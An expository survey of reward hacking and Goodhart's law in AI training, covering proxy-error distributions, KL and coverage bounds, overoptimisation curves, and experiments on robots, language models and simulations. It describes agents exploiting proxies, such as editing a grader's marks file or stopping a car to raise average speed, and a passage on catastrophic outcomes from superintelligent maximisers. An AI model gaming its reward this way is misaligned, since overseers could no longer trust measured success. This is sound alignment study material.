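A *greedy* algorithm gives whichever answer the fitted grader marks highest. Its regret is at most 2 × sqrt(C_all − 1) × γ. C_all is the average of 1/p over questions, where p is the lowest probability that the reference policy gives to any answer that some grader in the class would rank first. The reference policy must therefore have covered every answer that the optimiser could choose. A *pessimistic* algorithm subtracts from each policy's average mark a penalty that grows with that policy's coverage coefficient. Its regret is at most 2 × sqrt(C* − 1) × γ, where C* is the coverage coefficient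 of a single optimal policy.

In the invented-source example, γ is about 0.01. If the class contains a grader that ranks the flawed answer first, C_all is 10,000 and the greedy bound is about 2, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the same grader and data, the pessimistic bound is about 0.0002, because the optimal policy always gives an ordinary answer and so its C* is barely more than 1.

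The definition of C_all also shows a drawback of flexible reward models. If no grader in the class could rank the flawed answer first, the greedy algorithm would not need data on it. A more flexible class may contain a better grader, but it also increases the number of answers that a mistaken grader could rank first, so the algorithm may need data on more answers.

### Errors that do little harm, and errors that help

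These bounds depend on the size of the errors and on the final policy, but not on the path training takes to reach it. Policy gradient training changes the policy gradually, and the path affects which errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this path in a simplified model with a single question and no sampling noise.

In their model, each answer has an internal score, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the simplest version, training raises an answer's score at a speed equal to

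(probability of the answer) × (its proxy reward − the policy's current average proxy reward).

An answer with a below-average mark therefore loses score. If the correct mark was even lower, or somewhat higher, the error usually makes no difference unless the answer was actually the best one.

Training barely changes the probability of a very rare answer at first, whatever its reward. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards on sufficiently rare answers hardly change the trained policy over a limited training time. The answers must be extremely rare, so this result doesn't contradict the example of the invented source. With a reward error of 1, features of length 1, and a tolerated difference of 0.1 between the policies trained with and without the error, the flawed answer must be rarer than about 1 in 110,000 for the guarantee to hold after one unit of training time, and rarer than 1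 in 2 billion after two. A flaw that occurs once in 10,000 answers is too common for this guarantee, but it might still do no harm in a short run, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Some reward errors even speed up learning, such as giving a mediocre answer too low a reward. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all other answers have a true reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training on the true reward raises the best answer's score at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, and the mediocre answer's score at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, which is 26 times as fast. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, it rarely gives the best one, and learning stalls.

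Suppose the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer starts to lose score, and the best answer gains faster than before, at 0.020. This grader does badly on the usual measure, mean squared error, which is 0.30 × 1.8², or 0.97. But Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The benefit is in speed, because the best answer has the highest reward under both graders. Giving a bad answer a moderately high mark has the opposite effect and can stall training, even if the best answer has a higher mark.

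They found a similar effect when training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model earned half a point for each instruction it followed, it could end up learning only the easier one if it was much more likely to follow that one at the start. When only fully correct answers earned a reward, the model could learn both. In some further tests, however, half points worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Whether an inaccurate reward helps therefore depends on what the policy already does.

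### Accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually judge reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the fraction of test cases in which the model scores the preferred answer above the others. Shang and colleagues tested how well this predicts the result of training. They trained each of four language models, with one to three billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models, running each pairing three times. They used ArmoRM, a reward model outside the 13, as a stand-in for the true reward. For each language model, they compared the order of the reward models by accuracy with their order by how much training with them improved the true reward.

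The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was always below 0.4 and in some settings negative. The pattern was similar on another set of questions, when accuracy was measured on a public benchmark, and when a GPT model judged the answers. The researchers also devised an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted improvement better, as their theory suggests, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

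With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the true relationship could be moderately strong or absent. The reward treated as true was also a model's output. Still, developers use accuracy to choose among reward models of this kind, and it was a poor guide here.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a reward model's overall accuracy did not reveal a specific error, and training then made that error more common. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The proxy reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of video and estimates the probability that the robot has done what it was told. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same policy using the simulator's record of whether the middle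 drawer was open as the reward. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and opened the upper drawer.

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The changes after training, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
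| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The margins of error are roughly 3 to 5 points, so the small increases in the last two rows could be due to chance. The success rate rose with either reward model, so an engineer who watched only that rate would have thought training was going well. This is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the true reward depends on success alone. But if the true reward subtracts as much for opening the wrong drawer as it adds for a success, the gain from training on Robometer disappears.

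Robometer had looked accurate before training, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures alone, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. These were 17% of all failures, and in most of the others the robot achieved little. Robometer scored successes above the other failures about 91% of the time, so the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91, is about 0.85. Unlike the error in the invented-source example, this one was common, but averaging over easy cases hid it.

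Luo and colleagues explain the result by comparing average scores. When training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, light training makes a type of outcome more frequent if its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Both successes and wrong-object failures therefore became more frequent, replacing attempts that achieved little. This did not require the reward model to score the wrong drawer above the right one.

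They applied this rule to a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy, and predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements of the cubes. After training, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%, and never in the other two. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, the change in how often wrong-object failures occurred had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average score and the overall average, and 0.10 with Robometer's accuracy at telling them from successes.

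The drawer result also held on a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each reward. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record and 8.3% before training. The difference of 14.2 percentage points between the two rewards has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The last row of the table shows the results of a test in which the researchers removed the suspected cause. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. An open upper drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-object failures rose no more than they did with the simulator's record.

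Checking a reward model in this way before training takes 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, whereas one training run takes 5,040. The predictions were right in all nine studies, although the researchers made two of them after training. But someone must first think of the failure and label the attempts that show it. A check on 512 attempts would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

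## What happens to the true reward as optimisation gets stronger

In the running example, best-of-2 improved the writer's answers, but best-of-100 made them worse than the untuned writer's. The chance of no bluff among N draws is 0.99^N, and the chance that all N are plainly wrong is 0.39^N, so the true return is 8 × 0.99^N − 6 × 0.39^N. As N grows, the return measured by the grader's marks keeps rising, but the true return rises from 5.58 at N = 1 to a peak of 7.55 at N = 5, then falls, and is below 5.58 from N = 36 onwards.

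With other proxies, the true reward can level off or keep rising for as long as the search continues. The outcome depends mainly on how common the proxy's very large errors are and whether they fall on bad answers.

### Errors that are independent of the true value

Suppose the proxy score of an answer is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error independent of V. If V and X each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, answers with a score of 4 have an average true value of 2, because V and X have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

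Best-of-100 selects an answer with an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. For best-of-10,000, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. The score overstates the true value, but more search still gives better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal variables, in which the true value's share of any gain in score is its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the error's. If the error's variance is three times the true value's, the share is a quarter, and the true value still rises with the score.

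Other errors behave differently. To keep the arithmetic short, let V be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, with half the answers good. An optimiser keeps only answers that score at least t. A good answer needs an error of at least t − 1 to pass and a bad one needs an error of at least t, so the fraction of good answers among those that pass is

P(X ≥ t−1) / [ P(X ≥ t−1) + P(X ≥ t) ].

The table gives this fraction for a standard normal error, for an exponential error with P(X ≥ x) = e^(−x), and for a power-law error with P(X ≥ x) = 1/x³ when x is at least 1.

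| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A good answer needs one unit less error than a bad one to pass the same threshold, and how much this helps depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Under the normal distribution, an error above 4 is about 43 times as rare as an error above 3, and the ratio keeps growing further out, so hardly any of the answers that pass a high threshold are bad. Under the exponential distribution the ratio is always 2.7, so raising the threshold doesn't change the share of good answers among those selected. Under the power law, an error above 100 is only 3% rarer than an error above 99, so the one-unit advantage makes almost no difference at high thresholds and the selected answers are hardly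 better than a random sample.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the two outer columns. If the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

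Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". But an independent error can't lower the expected true value below the average, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify such cases by the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top-scoring candidates. Further optimisation is useless in the weak form of Goodhart's law, where this correlation is close to zero, and harmful in the strong form, where it is negative. They prove that when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an exponentially distributed error gives the weak form, and the expected value of the goal stays constant beyond a certain threshold. A power-law error gives the strong form, and the expected value rises before falling back to the goal's average.

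The correlation is negative even though the error is independent of the goal, because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. With the power law in the table, errors above x average 1.5x. At a threshold of 10, bad answers that pass have errors of at least 10, so they score 15 on average. Good answers that pass have errors of at least 9, averaging 13.5, so their average score is 14.5, which is lower than that of the bad answers.

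For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit: the fraction of candidates an optimiser keeps should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, this ratio is 0.14, so choosing fewer than the top 14% may be counter-productive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much less strict if excellent candidates are also fairly common. When both goal and error follow power laws, the proxy remains an excellent guide if the goal has the heavier tail. In one example where the error had the heavier tail, the ratio was 1/256, but harm began only when the optimiser kept fewer than about one candidate in 4 million.

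### Errors that depend on the true value

The grader's errors depend on the true value. It is wrong by ten marks on bluffs, which are the worst answers, and right on everything else. Its marks lie between 0 and 10, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The true return still falls to zero, so heavy tails are not the only danger.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier when the goal is lower. Very high scores then come mostly from very bad candidates, and the expected goal falls without limit as optimisation gets stronger. Checking only the mean and variance of the error at each value of the goal would not reveal the problem.

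*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and classifies cases by what happens to the expected goal.

| Form | As the proxy score rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Independent power laws, with a heavier tail for the goal |
| Benign | The correlation disappears but the goal approaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
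| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal with an independent exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | The bluffs in the running example |

"Strong" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier paper. An independent power-law error, which brings the goal back to its average, counts as strong under the earlier definition but weak under this one.

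When goal and error are jointly normal, dependence changes the numbers but usually not the outcome. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if large errors tend to accompany high values of the goal. Among candidates whose score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without this assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, so the goal falls as the proxy score rises. Joint normality makes the relationship between the two a straight line, so it is the same for ordinary candidates as for extreme ones. A modest test on ordinary candidates would therefore reveal the negative correlation.

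Light tails offer much less protection without that straight line. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V and exactly right for answers with V above 1. Yet a score of 10 almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of that size. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the answers that pass it approaches 1. If the same error applied to every answer, the expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would rise without limit. Making the proxy more accurate on the best answers therefore makes the result of strong optimisation worse.

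An error with a heavier tail can do less harm than one with a lighter tail. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is always positive and large errors tend to occur when it is small. Among candidates scoring above 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if the error has a power-law tail of 1/x², but about 0.0001 if the tail is 1/x⁴. The lighter tail gives the worse result because the goal has to be even closer to zero for an error of a given size to occur.

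### A small KL divergence is not enough

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the reference policy, to keep the two close. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while their KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

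For example, under the reference policy, the power-law error from the table exceeds 1,000 with probability one in a billion. Suppose that tuning raises this to one in a hundred without changing the relative probabilities of all other outcomes. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is 0.01 × log(10⁷) plus a small negative term, or about 0.15, which is less than the 0.19 that the standard formula gives for best-of-2.

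A policy can achieve the same gain with a smaller KL divergence by targeting larger, rarer errors. An error above one million has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one case in 100,000, so its average true value hardly changes. If the error were exponential, achieving the same gain this way would require a KL divergence of about 15, however large the targeted errors were. The coverage coefficient, unlike the KL divergence, is higher for the second policy, at about 100 million compared with about 100,000 for the first.

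The KL penalty works as intended if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if the true value has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty reaches any desired level of true value once the penalty is weak enough.

The heavy-tail result is about which policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty both the proxy reward and the divergence would grow, which might let the true value grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a cap on the divergence. Once the proxy reward is high, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more severe, and can stay within the cap by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

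To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extremely high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which is far too little for that divergence to make the exploit catastrophic. These tests covered small models and measured the distribution of rewards, from which the distribution of errors can only be inferred. Kwa and colleagues also expect that real errors are not independent of the true value.

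### Where a boundary turns the policy

The true reward can fall even with no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation for Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The return is a linear function on this solid, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which its return rises fastest.

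For a single question with three possible answers, the solid is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. Suppose a detailed answer has a true reward of 10 and a mark of 8, a flattering answer has a true reward of 7 and a mark of 10, and an irrelevant answer has 0 for both. The initial policy gives each answer a third of the time, so its true return is 5.67.

The average mark rises fastest if the policy takes probability from the irrelevant answer and moves two thirds of it to the flattering answer and one third to the detailed one. This also raises the true return, because irrelevant answers score badly on both the proxy and the true reward. When the irrelevant answer's probability reaches zero, the detailed answer has probability 4/9 and the flattering one 5/9, and the true return is 8.33. The policy is now on an edge of the triangle, and it can raise the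 average mark only by replacing detailed answers with flattering ones. The true return therefore falls, ending at 7.

The final policy is still better than the initial one, so this is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. With more situations and actions, the path can meet many boundaries, and each one changes the path's direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions by the angle between their directions, which is about 28 degrees in this example. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the initial policy is not on a boundary, the true return rises until the path meets a boundary. A smaller angle makes a later fall less likely. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that each successive stretch of the path raises the proxy more slowly than the one before, which makes a fall in true return more likely as optimisation continues.

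To find out how often such falls occur, they ran simulations in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward, and optimised it at different strengths. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The algorithm calculated its policies directly instead of learning them from samples, so sampling noise can't explain the falls. But the percentage depends on the environments and proxies they chose, and it counts even tiny falls. It shows that falls are common in simple settings with ordinary bounded rewards, but not how common they are in practice.

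### Curves measured with a gold reward model

Measuring the true reward of language models at many levels of optimisation would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of many pairs, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's scores.

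The gold score usually rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gains in gold score closely followed

best-of-N: d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. In the first formula α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the errors outweigh it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 draws, and the gain would vanish only at about 24 million draws. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain vanishes at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies gave better curves, as did more data once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons.

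Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Even so, the formulas only describe data and have not been derived. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Theory gives a reason to expect the square root of the KL divergence to matter. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most the range of the reward times sqrt(KL/2). In the running example, this limit is about 2.6 for best-of-2, and the actual gain is 1.35. The limit applies even with a perfect proxy, so it explains why gains slow down but not why they reverse.

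Independent normal errors don't explain the reversal either, because with such errors the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that some other mechanism is responsible. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but the relationship between gold and proxy scores looked much more similar across the two methods. This suggests that KL divergence is a poor measure of how strongly a policy has been optimised.

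These experiments date from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 series. Their main limitation is that the gold standard was a model. When the gold model's score falls, people may not judge the policy's outputs to be worse. The gold model also labelled pairs with perfect consistency, unlike human annotators.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. This paper also used a model to judge success, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

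*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the formula. With M comparisons for training the proxy and a KL budget of K, performance is roughly proportional to

sqrt( min(log M, K) ).

Beyond a budget of about log M, up to a constant factor, further optimisation brings no benefit. The maximum benefit grows very slowly with more data: increasing M from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, and the maximum benefit by about 22%. The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, but it comes from an upper limit that a suitable procedure can reach, so a less suitable one could still do worse. In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, which is larger than the one from 2022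 but has the same limitation.

### Best-of-N when the answer can be checked

Huang and colleagues derive the rise and fall for best-of-N from the grader's mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's answers. Let R be the largest possible reward and C* the coverage coefficient of a good comparison policy. If N is large enough, the regret relative to that policy is at most a constant times

R × C* × log(R/ε) / N + sqrt(N) × ε.

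The first term is the risk that none of the N draws is a good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of selecting an answer because the grader overrates it, and it grows with N because a larger sample contains rarer answers.

With R = 1, C* = 16 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, the bound's two terms are 0.74 and 0.10 at N = 100. They are equal, at about 0.19 each, when N is about 380. At N = 10,000 the first term is below 0.01 but the second is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for rewards between 0 and 1.

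An upper bound can grow even when the actual regret does not, so Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any N that is not too small, there is a problem in which a good policy has a small coverage coefficient but the regret of best-of-N is at least about sqrt(N) × ε, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing N well only partly solves the problem. At the best N, the guaranteed regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas the best possible algorithm achieves regret proportional to ε. With the numbers above, that is about 0.39 compared with 0.04. The gap arises because N has to be large to find good answers but small to avoid the grader's errors.

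Best-of-N does better if the comparison policy makes no answer much more likely than the reference policy does. In the running example, the policy that always answers correctly raises the probability of a correct answer by a factor of only 1.67. A few draws are then enough to find a correct answer, and the first term shrinks exponentially with N, so N = 5 gives a true return of 7.55, close to the maximum of 8. But the second term remains, and a designer who doesn't know ε can't tell when to stop increasing N.

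Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, using the OASST reward model and several language models as reference policies. As N increased, accuracy rose above the reference policy's and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. This is important support for the earlier curves because the true reward here is whether the final answer is correct, not a gold model's score. But these curves are for a single reward model, so they don't show that every reward model fails in this way.

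### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

The proxies in the experiments so far were meant to track quality. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, instead used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on a proxy that ignored correctness. The model answered yes-or-no legal questions and earned reward for citations, legal jargon and length. It was instructed to end with a line giving its answer.

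On 320 test questions, accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 7.2%. Almost all of the drop came from missing answers, since the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The average response grew from 107 words to 193. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and by the end of training they typically reached that limit. The proxy still rewarded length beyond it, so the final line was often cut off. This resembles the boundary in the geometric account, because extra length does little harm until a response fills the limit, after which each added word displaces something else.

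Sahoo and Shenk interpret the result as evidence that the model learned not to commit itself, but they acknowledge that the length limit could explain part or all of it. They have not yet tested the same trained model with a higher limit, which would help settle the question.

The sample is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of this trained model's drop in accuracy. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed in the other direction. But there was only one training run, so the result doesn't show how much the effect would vary between runs.

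The sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning changed. After training, the model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training. The 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% runs from 49% to 79%, so the model may have been guessing. On a separate set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but after training the model answered only five of those questions and got one right.

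The experiment also provides little evidence about the shape of the curve, because Sahoo and Shenk measured accuracy at only three points, all in the first tenth of training. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 44.0% and then 33.3% as the proxy reward rose. Each figure is based on the 84 questions, so the margin of error on the total drop is about 15 percentage points. Accuracy showed no initial rise like the one in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, which is unsurprising because the proxy gave no credit for a correct answer. The logged KL divergence was below 0.01 at all three points. If that were the divergence over whole responses, the square-root limit would allow accuracy to change by only a few percentage points, so the logged figure is probably an average per token and not comparable with the divergences in the earlier curves.

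## What a more capable agent changes

Best-of-N with a larger N samples more of the answers that the reference policy could already give. A more capable agent can also bring about outcomes that no written answer could, for example if the company lets the writer look up accounts, issue refunds and edit files. As the agent learns how customers and staff react, it gets better at predicting the outcomes of its actions. If the company keeps the grader's marks in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can also raise its marks without improving any answer.

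The reference policy never edited the marks, so any policy that edits them has an infinite coverage coefficient, and the earlier regret bound gives no guarantee for it. A designer who expects the agent to become more capable would therefore want a proxy that is safe to optimise whatever the agent can do.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such proxies exist. As before, J is a policy's true return and Ĵ its proxy return. They call a proxy *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

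Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable over a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because it scores some better and worse policies equally but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

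The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 in both proxy and true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 90% of the time, earns 0.9 in proxy reward and 1.9 in true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

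An example with one question and three possible answers shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the true rewards are 10 for a good answer, 7 for a middling one and 0 for a bad one, and the grader's marks are 10, 5 and 0. The grader ranks the answers correctly. But a policy that gives the good answer 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time averages 6 on both measures, whereas always giving the middling answer earns 7 in true reward and 5 in marks. The random policy therefore gets higher marks even though its true reward is lower. For the marks to rank every pair of policies correctly, they would have to equal the true rewards, with the middling answer marked 7, or differ from them only by an added constant, a positive scale factor or both.

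With many situations, choosing actions at random at each step differs from choosing a whole policy at random. In a corridor, an agent that picks left or right afresh at every step wanders, while one that picks a direction once keeps going. The proof therefore uses occupancy measures, on which every return is a linear function. If two linear functions rise in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets allows such steps.

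Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same effects, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Adding policies to the set can create a pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, but it cannot remove such a pair. A proxy that is unhackable for a simple agent may therefore become hackable when the agent can carry out more policies, or can control more finely how often it does each thing.

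However, hackability is only weak evidence that a proxy will cause harm, because the definition ignores how much true reward is at stake and whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. With marks of 10, 5 and 0, the policy with the highest average mark always gives the good answer, so complete optimisation does no harm. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy, and by that definition this grader is not hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition is arguably too strict. They also point out that a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is often harmless, because training is unlikely to find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change in the process.

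### Sudden changes in early experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran early experiments on how capability affects reward hacking. They devised nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game, and trained networks of different sizes, the largest being between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. With five of the proxies, larger networks eventually earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was abrupt.

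In one simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true reward penalised long journeys, while the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks controlled a joining car sensibly and slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road, which an engineer extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted. With that car stopped, the many cars already on the motorway could keep moving, so the average speed rose, but the average journey time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

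Besides the agent's size, Pan and colleagues varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In the video game, longer training raised both rewards at first, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In the traffic simulation, more precise control left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection in the epidemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect.

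For some proxies, greater capability did not lower the true reward. In one version of a video game, the proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and so scored more, although some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start while the game continued.

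The count of five also depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin experiment, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk, as the proxy rewarded them for doing, but treatment cost more, and cost was the measure of true reward. The networks were small and the proxies deliberately flawed, so the experiments show that capability thresholds can occur, but not how often they occur in current systems.

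### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information an extremely capable agent's proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable.

In the model, an outcome is everything the agent will observe, such as all the future requests, data and logs of a software system. An environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that the true reward r* depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. Imitating people's actions would be a different kind of objective.

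The designer first fixes a proxy reward r̂. The agent then learns everything about the environment and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues measure how much can be learned about the true reward r* from the proxy by their *mutual information* I(r*; r̂), in bits. If the designer describes what they want in a k-bit message, and the agent builds the proxy from that message, the mutual information is at most k.

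They compare the agent with two baselines:

- The *contemporary value* V₀ is the highest expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the highest expected true reward that results when an agent with full knowledge of the environment maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them.

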